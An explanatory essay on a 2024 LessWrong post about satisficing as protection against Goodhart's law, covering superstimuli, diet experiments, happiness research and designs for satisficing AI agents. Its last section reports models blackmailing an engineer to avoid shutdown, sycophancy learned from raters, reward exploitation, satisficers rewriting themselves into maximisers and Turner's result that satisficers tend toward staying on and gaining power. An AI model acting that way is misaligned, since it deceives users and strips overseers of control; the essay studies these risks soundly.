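# "Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart": the 2024 essay and earlier proposals for agents that stop at good enough

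## What is the essay, and what problem does it address?

*Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* is an informal essay about how far to trust pleasure as a guide to action. JenniferRM posted it on 16 August 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that cannot be measured or stated directly. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone pushes it hard as a target. Satisficing means accepting a good enough option instead of seeking the best one. JenniferRM recommends satisficing as a protection against Goodhart's law, mainly to people adjusting their own habits, and suggests that AI researchers and AI systems could reason the same way.

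The essay takes about eight minutes to read, and it drew modest approval and little discussion. LessWrong's *Satisficer* page showed it with 45 points and two comments in March 2026, and the site's *Goodhart’s Law* page showed 47 points and still two comments in September. One comment is from a reader who offered thanks, already lived by something like the essay's advice, and thought that a method which fails for perfect agents with infinite computing power might still work well enough for "regular bounded agents". The other is JenniferRM's short reply. Neither comment challenges the argument, and no later LessWrong post appears to cite the essay by title. For comparison, Stuart Armstrong's one-minute post from 2011, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, has fewer points (39) but 70 comments.

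### A candy bar as a misleading signal

JenniferRM wrote the essay in response to *Goodhart's Law and Emotions*, a link to a Substack article that a user called Zero Contradictions had shared on 7 July 2024. The post had a net score of zero when JenniferRM wrote, and only two points by September 2026. But JenniferRM called it "admirable" and described its author as a fairly new user who had re-invented ideas related to superstimuli.

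The explanation JenniferRM quotes comes from a comment on that post by a user called noggin-scratcher. A superstimulus triggers a response more strongly than the stimulus for which the response evolved. Noggin-scratcher's first example is a candy bar, whose makers balance sugar, fat, salt and flavour until it is more appetising than any food in nature. Another is "news" designed to provoke outrage, which captures attention better than anything villagers could have told each other about recent events.

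The concept comes from the study of animal behaviour, where Niko Tinbergen coined the term "supernormal stimuli" for imitations that attract animals more than the real thing does. The Scientist describes experiments in which male stickleback fish ignored a real male and fought a dummy with a brighter red underside, and mother birds preferred to feed a fake beak on a stick if it was wider and redder than a real chick's.

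In the candy bar example, sweetness is a proxy for nutrition. An animal cannot measure a food's nutritional value before eating it, but it can taste sugar, and where most sweet things are ripe fruit, a liking for sugar leads it to nutritious food. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, classify diet this way, with nutrition and health as the goal and the reward from sweetness and saltiness as the proxy. They treat dopamine, a chemical messenger, as one of the brain's proxies for value, and they cite excessive unhealthy eating and drug addiction as cases where pursuing activities that trigger dopamine undermines the function of the system. The biology is well established, but describing it as a failure of proxies is their own proposal, and they offer no new experiment to test it.

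The taste for sweetness did little harm when figs were the sweetest food available. Optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a choice process favours options that score high on the proxy, has since increased. A confectioner who tries many recipes and keeps the ones customers crave most is selecting for craving without selecting for nutrition.

### Two ways a proxy comes loose

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, in which a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control. The law is better known as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". John and colleagues open with a case from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid residents for each rat's tail they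 delivered. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats then began to appear around the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. The causal form occurs when an intervention changes the link between the proxy and the goal. The adversarial form occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as Hanoi's rat breeders did. The other two, regressional and extremal, require only someone who chooses by the proxy, so they are the most relevant to a person deciding what to eat.

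Regressional Goodhart is what happens when one selects on a noisy measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error, so that whoever picks a high M picks partly for a high G and partly for a lucky error. Suppose that the nutritional value of foods follows a bell curve around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that taste equals nutritional value plus an independent error, which follows a bell curve around zero with the same standard deviation. On average, half of any surplus in taste is then error:

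expected G = 50 + ½ × (M − 50)

A food that scores 70 for taste is worth 60 on average, and one that scores 90 is worth 70, so the gap between score and worth grows from 10 points to 20. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact measure. But the food that scores 90 is still the better choice, and a diner who always picks the tastiest dish eats as well as anyone can when judging by taste alone.

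That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post from May 2023, one can select as hard as one likes if the errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, but should hold back if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy tails, an enormous score may come almost entirely from an enormous error.

Extremal Goodhart is worse. It occurs when the search for a high score leads to unfamiliar cases where the old correlation no longer holds. Suppose that a food of sweetness s has nutritional value s − s²/20. For fruits with a sweetness of 1, 2 and 3, the values are 0.95, 1.8 and 2.55, close enough to a straight line that "sweeter is better" fits everything an animal is likely to have met. The rule works up to a sweetness of 10, where the value peaks at 5. At 20 the value is zero, and at 25 it is −6.25. The squared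 term was too small to notice among the fruits. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They also describe a change of regime, in which the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its designers allowed for.

These examples call for different responses. With bell-curve noise, it is enough to discount the score, and there is no reason to stop early. With the curved relationship, an eater who stops at a sweetness of 8 gets a value of 4.8, while one who continues to 20 gets zero. Sweetness alone doesn't show where the peak is, so an eater who wants to stop in time needs other information, such as symptoms elsewhere in the body or the fact that earlier generations ate nothing similar.

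### Maximising, and Simon's alternative

Economists and AI researchers usually discuss such choices in terms of utility, a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, an action with an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

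Maximising utility can do harm when the utility pursued is only a proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example in which true utility is the sum of happiness and beauty. Resources are limited, so with x units of happiness and y of beauty, 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. Someone who has 3 units of each has a true utility of 6. Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose that a maximiser pursues happiness alone. It diverts all resources to happiness and ends with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty, which lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. If the starting point is 2 units of each, true utility instead rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25. Whether maximising the proxy does harm in this example depends on how much beauty there was to lose.

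AI developers often use a reward model, a model trained to score an AI system's outputs, as a proxy for the quality of those outputs. When they train a system to score highly, they select for the score and hope that quality comes with it.

An ideal maximiser would have less of this problem. *AISC team report*, a 2023 post from a project at the AI Safety Camp research programme, describes an agent whose beliefs capture all the available information about its goals. Such an agent could maximise expected utility and still avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allowed, because it would anticipate the proxy's overestimates and correct for them, for example by counting a score of 90 as a 70. Whether stopping short is worth anything therefore depends on how far real agents fall below this ideal.

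In the 1950s, Herbert Simon developed a theory of choice that started from that shortfall. Simon was an American social scientist who trained in political science and received the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for work on decision-making in organisations, according to *Herbert Alexander Simon* in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* criticised the "economic man" of textbook theory, who can put a value on every outcome and work out which action ranks highest. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted to replace economic man with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have.

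The main simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory; psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level. The agent first looks for a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory, then for an action whose possible outcomes all fall within that set, and can stop once it finds one. Simon tried the method on chess, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move, he cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. He soon named this kind of behaviour "satisficing".

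One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He also argued that if every extra dollar matters less than the one before, a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation of what the seller cares about. In a 1953 draft of the paper, he suggested that the threshold, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

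Simon's seller stops because searching is costly and the next offer is uncertain, even though $25,000 would clearly be better than $16,000. JenniferRM would stop because, beyond some point, a higher score may no longer mean a better result. Satisficing as Simon described it saves computation. The idea that it also protects an agent from a misleading score is a separate claim.

John and colleagues connect the two, although JenniferRM cites neither them nor Simon. They give three reasons why decision systems rely on proxies. Many abstract goals cannot be observed directly, no finite system can predict every situation in which a proxy will fail, and an agent that chooses consistently has to rank its options on a single scale. All three apply because every real decision-maker is physical and has limited capacity. The same limits keep a chess player from computing the best move and an animal from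 computing the best diet, so the animal uses taste as a proxy.

JenniferRM observed that many AI researchers in 2024 worried about Goodhart's law and dismissed satisficing, yet for agents with finite resources "these two ideas have a lot to say to and about each other". The thesis is that an agent that cannot work out everything that is good for it has to rely on rough signals. Because those signals are most trustworthy when they are not optimized too hard, the agent should use them to improve things until they are good enough, then stop. The signal that concerns JenniferRM most is joy, which the essay treats as a measurement rather than the thing to increase, like a report from another scientist that is usually informative but occasionally based on fake data. Someone who lives this way will "leave hedons on the table" (a hedon is a unit of pleasure), and JenniferRM accepts that loss. The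 essay does not claim to settle what an agent with unlimited power should pursue.

The essay offers advice but no formula for where "good enough" lies. JenniferRM mentioned having some mathematical ideas for putting the approach into practice but preferred, at least for a while, to discuss them in person.

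## What does the essay tell a person to do, and is the advice sound?

The advice in *Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* is for people who understand their own feelings well enough to manipulate them. Someone who has worked out what triggers their joy can use that knowledge to get more of it. JenniferRM decided when young not to live that way, and the essay describes the alternative loosely, with many asides. It comes down to four steps:

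1. Notice a feeling, such as the pleasure of eating something sweet.
2. Ask what the feeling was tracking when evolution or culture built it.
3. Pursue that thing by ordinary means, through small changes of habit.
4. Consult the feeling afterwards, as evidence about whether the change was a good one.

For sweetness, JenniferRM answers the question in step 2 by saying that our ancestors were often short of food. Ripe fruit was a rare chance to fuel up and perhaps put on some fat for the winter, so the goal is a well-fuelled body.

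The feeling of being in control is another example. *Goodhart's Law inside the human mind*, a related online essay, describes gambling addicts who play slot machines because the steady rhythm makes them feel in control, even while gambling ruins their lives. Some of them dislike winning because it interrupts the rhythm. The essay also quotes someone called Rossin, who noticed that many good moments came from planning something and then doing it. Rossin started to organise and schedule more, and reported that unexplained bouts of anxiety disappeared. Unlike the gamblers, who chase the feeling itself, Rossin found out what it was tracking and pursued that. This is one person's report, but it is close to what JenniferRM recommends.

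Step 2 can easily go wrong, and step 4 exists to catch its mistakes. JenniferRM calls evolution "pretty dumb", so a feeling probably tracks its target only roughly. Culture is no better, and often works against people's freedom and happiness. A person can therefore only guess at the answer to "what is this feeling for?", and will pursue the wrong thing if the guess is wrong.

The method deliberately gives up some pleasure. A bowl of peaches is less exciting than a box of chocolates, and JenniferRM would not try to make up the difference. In return, the eater stays in the range where pleasure and nutrition still go together. JenniferRM expects this to work "at least for a while, at least for small amounts of optimization pressure". The person checks their theory of what is good for them against their feelings, and the reverse, because either can be wrong. If the theory is wrong and the change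 is small, bad feelings have time to show up before much harm is done, but a drastic change may do the harm first. JenniferRM offers this as a prediction and does not say how small the change must be.

### The olive-oil diet

To show how a theory can go wrong, JenniferRM constructs a deliberately silly argument:

1. Evolution made glucose feel good simply to keep the body fuelled, which any agent with a body would want.
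2. Olive oil is a cheap and excellent fuel, so one can get all one's calories from it and take vitamins for the rest.
3. The brain will complain, but a person who is not a hedonist should ignore the complaints.

A tablespoon of olive oil has about 120 calories, so getting 2,000 calories a day from it would take nearly 17 tablespoons. With vitamin pills, that would supply enough energy but almost no protein. The argument therefore fails at step 2, which treats "fuel plus vitamins" as everything a body needs from food and so makes calories a proxy for nutrition, just as sweetness was.

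Step 3 makes this mistake dangerous. JenniferRM predicts intense cravings for carbohydrates and sugar, and warns that the diet might kill someone who used willpower to stay on it. Suppose cravings this strong occur nine times in ten on a harmful diet and three times in ten on a harmless one. Someone who started with even odds should, once the cravings arrive, think the diet three times as likely to be harmful as harmless. Ignoring the cravings makes sense only if they are equally likely on either diet, and the argument gives no reason to believe that.

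But a craving for sugar also misleads people in sweet shops. It is presumably more trustworthy here because someone who has eaten no carbohydrate for days, unlike someone surrounded by chocolate, is in something like the shortage for which the craving evolved. Even then, the craving is a better reason to stop the diet than a guide to what should replace it, since sugar would not supply the missing protein.

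JenniferRM proposes keeping plenty of delicious fruit around, especially in summer, and enjoying it in a normal way. This avoids both fighting the taste for sweetness and trying what JenniferRM calls a "crazy scheme" to have the superstimulus without the harm. The plan's main advantage is that it hardly depends on theory, since eating fruit would still be sound advice if the story about ancestral winters were wrong.

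### The five heuristics

The essay then offers five heuristics. The first is "simple easy willpower", which JenniferRM thinks of as agreement between the parts of one's mind and associates with low-stress habits such as fastening a seatbelt, skipping the sauce or leaving some carbohydrates on the plate.

"Strong scary willpower", in contrast, is the ability to reason one's way to a new behaviour and try it despite cravings or other bad feelings. JenniferRM doesn't rule this out, but says that someone trying it for the first time should predict exactly which feelings will make it hard and how, and should probably stop if the prediction is wrong. This is a sensible test of self-knowledge, but it would not reliably stop the olive-oil diet, because a drinker who correctly predicted sugar cravings would carry on. It would help to decide beforehand how strong or lasting a predicted craving must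 be before it also counts as a reason to stop.

The third heuristic, which is central to the method, is to ignore pleasure and happiness when choosing between actions and use them in a "debrief" afterwards. JenniferRM reasons that a person has far more needs than anyone can list or hold in working memory. If a new activity turns out to be enjoyable, it probably met most of them, including those the person could not have named.

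The fourth is to rely on good habits in times of stress. JenniferRM gives the example of startup founders who eat and sleep well without thinking about it while they deal with business problems, and says they "probably have a better chance" of success. The essay gives no data for this, but the advice is plausible and takes little effort to follow.

Finally, JenniferRM treats untraditional production methods as a red flag for complex inputs such as food. JenniferRM tentatively thinks meat grown in vats is fine, but plans to wait until its early enthusiasts have moved on to something else, by which time there should be plenty of evidence about it. This preference for tradition is in tension with the essay's distrust of culture, since tobacco and alcohol are traditional too. Long use is good at exposing harms that appear quickly, but much worse at exposing those that take decades, especially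 when everyone in the community has the same habit.

### Seth Roberts and the limits of feeling fine

After the olive-oil example, JenniferRM mentions a "low key rationalist" saint who tried similar things and died of "a weird heart thing". This appears to be Seth Roberts, whom the essay later names as someone to admire but not to imitate. Roberts was a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who experimented on himself for decades and wrote *The Shangri-La Diet*.

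Roberts's use of oil was far milder than the parody. He told ABC News, in *Oil and Water* (2005), that he took one tablespoon of extra virgin olive oil a day, and sugar water when he was in a café. He said he had lost 35 pounds in three months. He did this to reduce his appetite. In *Self-experimentation as a source of new ideas* (2004), he proposed that flavours associated with calories raise the level of body fat that the body tries to maintain, so calories without flavour should not raise it. He reported much less hunger than usual while losing weight on unflavoured fructose water. So he was not overriding his cravings, and a person watching for cravings would have had no reason to stop.

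Some of Roberts's experiments were close to the method JenniferRM recommends. He made small, reversible changes and measured the very thing he wanted to improve. In the early 1990s he often woke too early, still tired, and he recorded each day whether this had happened. It happened on 8 of 21 days when he ate his usual breakfast, mostly oatmeal, and on 9 of the next 11, when he ate fruit. He went back to oatmeal for four days and woke too early on one of them, then ate fruit for another four and woke too early on all four. Later he tried skipping breakfast, and early waking became rare. It increased when he ate breakfast again and fell when he stopped. The fruit result surprised him, which makes expectation a less likely explanation. Roberts regarded such accidents as the main source of his ideas, so he would not have learned what he did if he had followed a rule of stopping for good at the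 first surprise.

His later work with butter was different. Roberts (2010) reports in *Arithmetic and Butter* that eating 60 grams a day made him about 30 milliseconds faster at simple sums. When he presented this at a meeting, a cardiologist warned that butter was unhealthy. Roberts answered that the evidence against butter came from population studies, in which people who avoid it also do many other things for their health, and that his own experiment was easier to interpret. His experiment may have been easier to interpret, but it provided evidence only about butter's effect on arithmetic, not its effect on health.

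Roberts made a similar leap in his final column. *Seth Roberts* (2014), a memorial blog post, quotes him explaining why he stopped believing that saturated fat is bad: "Something that improves your sleep is likely to improve your health." This treats sleep as a proxy for health, but a person can sleep well while their arteries narrow.

The statistician Andrew Gelman knew Roberts and once promoted the diet, but in *The rise and fall of Seth Roberts and the Shangri-La diet* (2023) he writes that he no longer believes in it. Gelman tried it for a few days, gave it up, ate less, and lost the weight anyway. He now attributes its successes to placebo and selection, because any gimmick can motivate people to eat less, and those who try one are often ready to eat less already. He also noticed that Roberts needed close to ten years to fix his sleep, whereas in later years nearly everything Roberts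 tried seemed to work. Weight and hours of sleep are fairly objective, but quizzes that people give themselves leave room for unconscious bias. JenniferRM's debrief has the same problem, because a person who hopes that a new habit is good for them is not a neutral judge of how much they enjoyed it.

Roberts collapsed while hiking near his home on 26 April 2014 and died at the age of 60. *Seth Roberts* reproduces notices from his blog that give the cause as occlusive coronary artery disease, with an enlarged heart as another significant condition, and mention that a full coroner's report was still to come. Blocked coronary arteries are a common cause of death, not an especially "weird" one. One death does not show that oil, butter or anything else in his diet caused the disease, and living to 90 would not have shown that the butter was safe. Nobody knows how long he would have lived on other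 food, and many men of his age die of the same condition without eating half a stick of butter a day. His case does illustrate that heart disease can develop in someone whose appetite, sleep and arithmetic all seem to be improving, so feelings are a useful check only on harms that people can feel.

### Does aiming at happiness backfire?

JenniferRM cites no research for the advice to ignore pleasure when choosing. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people who aim at happiness end up with less of it. In 2011, Iris Mauss and colleagues randomly divided participants into two groups. According to the Abigail Adams Institute's *Happiness, By the Way*, one group first read a passage that led them to value happiness by claiming that happier people have better relationships, careers and health. Both groups then watched a cheerful film clip. Those who had read the passage felt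 more disappointed with their own feelings, and this disappointment explained why they felt less positive overall.

The experiment supports a causal effect, but only a short-lived one in an artificial setting. Later studies have mostly used questionnaires, with mixed results. Valdivia-Salas, Lombas and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness*, surveyed 168 Spanish women and found that those who valued happiness excessively had more negative emotions, but found no overall effect on positive emotions or satisfaction with life.

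A larger study helps explain the inconsistency. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), Zerwas, Ford and colleagues argued that earlier questionnaires had mixed up aspiring to happiness, which means regarding it as a very important goal, with concern about happiness, which means judging how happy one is. They tested this in five samples totaling 1,815 people, including 593 online workers in the United States and Canada and 450 Yale undergraduates. Concern was associated with lower well-being, both at the time and later, but aspiration was not. Daily diaries suggested that this was partly because people who were concerned about happiness felt worse about their own feelings during pleasant events. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance for only one sample. All the results are correlations, so unhappiness may also make people start judging how happy they are.

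This is awkward for JenniferRM's third heuristic, which is to ignore happiness when making a choice and consider it when reviewing the choice. In the data from Zerwas and colleagues, wanting happiness is harmless, but judging it afterwards is risky. Some people even seem to do well by planning for pleasure. In *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness*, Hansenne (2021) contrasts valuing happiness with "prioritizing positivity" and recommends the latter in the title. People who prioritise positivity agree with statements such as "I structure my day to maximize my happiness", which is what JenniferRM advises against. In *How to be happy from east to west*, Zhang, Mahmoodi Kahriz and colleagues (2024) likewise associate a sociable and flexible pursuit of happiness with higher well-being. The research synthesis *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* lists several doubts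 about whether people can become happier, including that pursuing happiness is self-defeating. It says researchers have discarded most of these doubts, though possibly not this one.

JenniferRM's advice can be modified to account for this. Zerwas and colleagues point out that people can compare how they feel with how they want to feel without judging the result, so a debrief that asks "was that activity good for me?" is probably safer than one that asks "was I happy enough?". More importantly, these studies measure whether people who pursue happiness get it, while JenniferRM worries about people who do get it but lose the things it used to indicate, such as health. Much of this research would count a satisfied sugar addict as a success, even though the essay treats that outcome as a failure.

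### The weaknesses JenniferRM admits

JenniferRM expects some readers to object "no math, didn't read!" The reasons for withholding the mathematics are that other researchers may benefit if nobody proposes a solution too early, and that it is easier to keep track of one's influence in face-to-face conversation. But readers cannot check ideas they have not seen, so they have to judge the essay by its verbal argument.

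The most serious consequence is the lack of a threshold. Simon's house seller knew that $15,000 was satisfactory, but JenniferRM's reader has no such figure for telling "good enough" from mere caution. One test is whether the person can name a standard before starting and would keep trying new things until they met it. Roberts could have decided that waking too early once in ten days was acceptable. At 8 days in 21 he would have had to keep experimenting, and he could have stopped once he met the standard. Someone who is merely cautious stops whenever the next step looks risky, however bad things are now. JenniferRM's heuristics give several reasons to stop, such as an unexpected craving or an unfamiliar food, but none to continue, so a reader who is ill or miserable could follow all five and stay that way. A count of bad nights is still a proxy, but a person who stops at one in ten puts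 less pressure on it than one who insists on zero.

JenniferRM also admits that the strategy depends on other people taking risks. If everyone waited for others to try vat-grown meat, no one would get the evidence JenniferRM is waiting for. According to the essay, this is a moral flaw, and JenniferRM would have to take more risks if everyone adopted the approach. JenniferRM thinks the experimenters on TikTok, YouTube and Twitter deserve credit for the dangers they accept, but that many don't seem to realise they are accepting any. JenniferRM suggests that until these experimenters boast about their willingness to take risks, it may be morally tolerable not to take many oneself.

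Such caution is defensible as long as cautious people remain a minority. Waiting also helps only if the pioneers produce reliable evidence, and the essay complains that these experimenters mostly advertise how great their weird thing is. Thousands of people joined the message board for the Shangri-La diet, yet according to Gelman, Roberts never had any interest in running a controlled trial. Someone who waited ten years for the enthusiasts to finish would have read many testimonials and still not known whether the oil worked.

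Finally, JenniferRM admits that an artificial intelligence that somehow gained unlimited computing power would need an exact definition of the good, which satisficing does not provide. This hardly matters to a person deciding what to eat. The essay compares the AI's problem to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and that no real computer can carry out in full.

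It matters more for the AI systems that JenniferRM also had in mind. She hopes that "digital people" will read the essay and suggests using it to train them. But the method could fail even for an agent whose computing power was ordinary rather than infinite. Cravings protect the olive-oil drinker because willpower runs out and the harm builds up slowly enough to notice. An agent that could switch off its own warning signals, or make large changes before any warning arrived, would lose that protection.

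## How does the essay compare with earlier designs for satisficing agents?

*Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart* discusses AI only briefly, near the end. JenniferRM suggests that people working on "AI Benevolence" would benefit from a "periodic table" of normal, happy human attachments, listing the mechanisms that produce them and the reasons they might exist. One entry might trace the love of sweetness to ripe fruit and winters when food was scarce.

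JenniferRM thinks an AI could compile a similar table for itself by reasoning about its own reinforcement learning, in which behaviours that earn more reward become more common. For example, a chatbot that learned to agree with users because human raters rewarded agreeable answers could try to infer what the developers wanted the raters' approval to indicate, presumably that an answer was correct and useful, and aim for that. This is easier in one way than the same exercise for a person, because developers can look up how they rewarded a model, but nobody recorded how the human sweet tooth evolved. However, a model may not have access to those records, and its account of its own tendencies may be wrong.

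The last suggestion is to fine-tune existing AI systems, or train them further, on the essay's text. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested something similar in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They put models in fictional situations where the models could blackmail an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

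The researchers also found that training worked better when the examples included reasons. When they trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. This is encouraging for JenniferRM's essay, which mostly explains its advice. But the essay has only a few thousand tokens (word fragments), while one set of the researchers' stories had about 30 million. The tests also covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, not the pursuit of a misleading score. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in training that encourages it, which is the failure JenniferRM's essay addresses.

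### Would a satisficer stay one?

An AI that learned to satisfice might not keep doing so. Stuart Armstrong raised this problem in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure that it has built ten (0.9 × 10 = 9). A maximiser would build as many as it could.

Armstrong's worry concerns a satisficer that can rewrite its own code. Because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, having one around is at least as good, by the satisficer's own measure, as having another satisficer:

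E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

Here U is utility and E means expected value. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its target could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self, which may be simpler if rewriting itself is easy. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents punish maximisers. Otherwise, he concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless very well-designed rules prevent the switch.

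This shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but several commenters asked why an agent that already expected to meet its target would bother. A commenter called BruceyB answered with a case where it has to. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows beforehand that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, her expected utility is:

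- ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 if she stays a satisficer
- ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 if she becomes a maximiser

Only becoming a maximiser meets her target, so she rewrites herself.

BruceyB calls the example contrived. Sally has the problem partly because she judges each offer as it arrives. If she could commit before the toss to refusing the 9, she would meet her target without rewriting anything. Agents that use updateless decision theory already do this, because they choose a whole strategy in advance. Armstrong concluded that such agents would often behave like maximisers anyway. Another commenter replied that they would still have some freedom whenever several strategies met the target.

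Sally has no such freedom because 9 is the highest expected utility the game allows. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. The example therefore shows the risk of setting "good enough" close to the best possible result. JenniferRM does not recommend doing that and is willing to forgo some pleasure.

One commenter proposed capping the number of paperclips that count instead of the expected number. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of 10, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer. An agent that values min(paperclips, 9) gets no value from paperclips beyond the ninth, so the gamble is worth only 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to it and it prefers nine certain paperclips. A paperclip maximiser would take the gamble, so it would be a poor replacement for the capped agent. On Sally's game show, the capped agent has an expected utility of 8.5 whether it takes 9 paperclips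 or 10, so it gains nothing by becoming a maximiser.

Armstrong answered that an agent with a cap is a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. It may never stop working, because it can always do more to make sure that it has its nine paperclips. If it has a 99% chance of nine and a 1% chance of none, its expected utility is 8.91. Checking the paperclips and replacing any missing ones might raise the chance to 99.9% and the expected utility to 8.991. Armstrong warned that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively.

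By 2015 he thought satisficers had the more basic problem that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose a satisficer can meet its target by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else. It could also turn itself into a maximiser, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, before pressing the button. All of these meet the target. The designer has to build in a preference for doing the minimum necessary, which people imagine a satisficer already has.

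I think this is Armstrong's most serious objection, since it applies even to an agent that cannot rewrite itself. Simon's house seller avoids it by taking the first satisfactory offer. JenniferRM's preference for small changes and familiar food helps similarly by favouring some acceptable options over others. It rules out the cream cheese but is too vague to program.

### Several standards at once

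Armstrong's satisficer has a single target, whereas JenniferRM's debrief is meant to cover "roughly all of the constraints" that a person's brain can generate.

A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that having several targets might block his argument, since an agent that maximised one thing could ruin its chances of getting enough of another. One reply was that two targets can be merged into one. If the agent wants the expected value of U₁ to exceed N₁ and that of U₂ to exceed N₂, define

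U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and ask for an expected U₃ above zero. U₃ is the smaller of the two surpluses, so it is positive only when both are.

The merged target is stricter than the two separate targets, although the reply presents them as the same requirement. Suppose a coin flip leads to surpluses of either (+3, −1) or (−1, +3). Each surplus averages (3 − 1) / 2 = +1, so the agent meets both separate targets. But the smaller surplus is −1 however the coin lands, so the agent misses the merged target. The average of the smaller surplus is never higher than the smaller of the two averages, so an agent that meets the merged target also meets both separate ones.

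Which version is better depends on whether a surplus on one occasion makes up for a shortfall on another. It does for apples that keep well, but mostly not for food and sleep, since someone who alternates between hungry weeks and sleepless ones is not doing well on average. JenniferRM's debrief is closer to the merged version because it is about how one activity actually turned out, so something would feel wrong whichever way the coin landed.

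The commenter added that, even if merging is legitimate, the more things an agent has to keep above a threshold, the more likely it is that anything its designers left out is connected to one of them. This makes the missing thing harder to neglect, perhaps exponentially so. The other side replied that combining many values is sensible, but making a satisficer out of the combination is not.

The commenter's argument works if the checks fail independently. Suppose a person has twenty ways of noticing that something is wrong, each with a 20% chance of detecting a particular harm. If they are independent, all twenty will miss it only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012). But if they all depend on conscious sensation, they will all miss a painless harm, as seems to have happened with Seth Roberts's heart disease. A single blood test might have helped him more than another dozen checks based on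 sensation.

### Power without maximising

In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner gave a different reason to distrust satisficers, one that applies even without self-modification or an unusually high target. Turner's satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from all options whose expected utility reaches its threshold.

Suppose a robot can go left for a cherry or right for a choice between an apple and a banana. Its utilities for the three fruits are 10, 5 and 1 in some order, and its threshold is 8, so only the fruit worth 10 is acceptable. In two of the six ways to assign the utilities, the cherry is worth 10 and the robot goes left. In the other four, it goes right. The robot goes right more often because there are more fruits there, not because apples or bananas are better than cherries.

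Turner's theorem generalises this. If one set of outcomes contains n relabelled copies of another, then at least n times as many assignments of the utilities make the satisficer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. Power makes more outcomes reachable. An agent that is still running, with money and influence, can bring about far more than one that people have switched off, so for most assignments of utility a satisficer is more likely to choose an outcome that requires it to stay on. Asking for only 100 paperclips does not remove this tendency, which applies to any agent that chooses by expected utility alone, even one that minimises expected utility.

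The theorem supports weaker conclusions about any particular AI. It counts every assignment of utilities equally, but developers do not choose goals at random, and Turner acknowledged that the results ignore how people specify rewards in practice. The theorem also concerns agents competent enough to steer towards an outcome. In the video game Pac-Man, pressing random buttons soon gets the character killed, but a player who aims for a randomly chosen final position usually has to survive the first level.

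Turner suggested that one way out is a decision procedure with a built-in bias towards harmless behaviour, such as imitating what people do. JenniferRM's reliance on habit and tradition is this kind of bias, since it favours ordinary options whatever their score. It may therefore do more for safety than stopping at "good enough" does.

### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

SatisfIA, a project Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with no objective to maximise. Its agents have "aspirations", which are target values or ranges for some quantity. For instance, the project would ask a climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximise a formula that combines warming and GDP.

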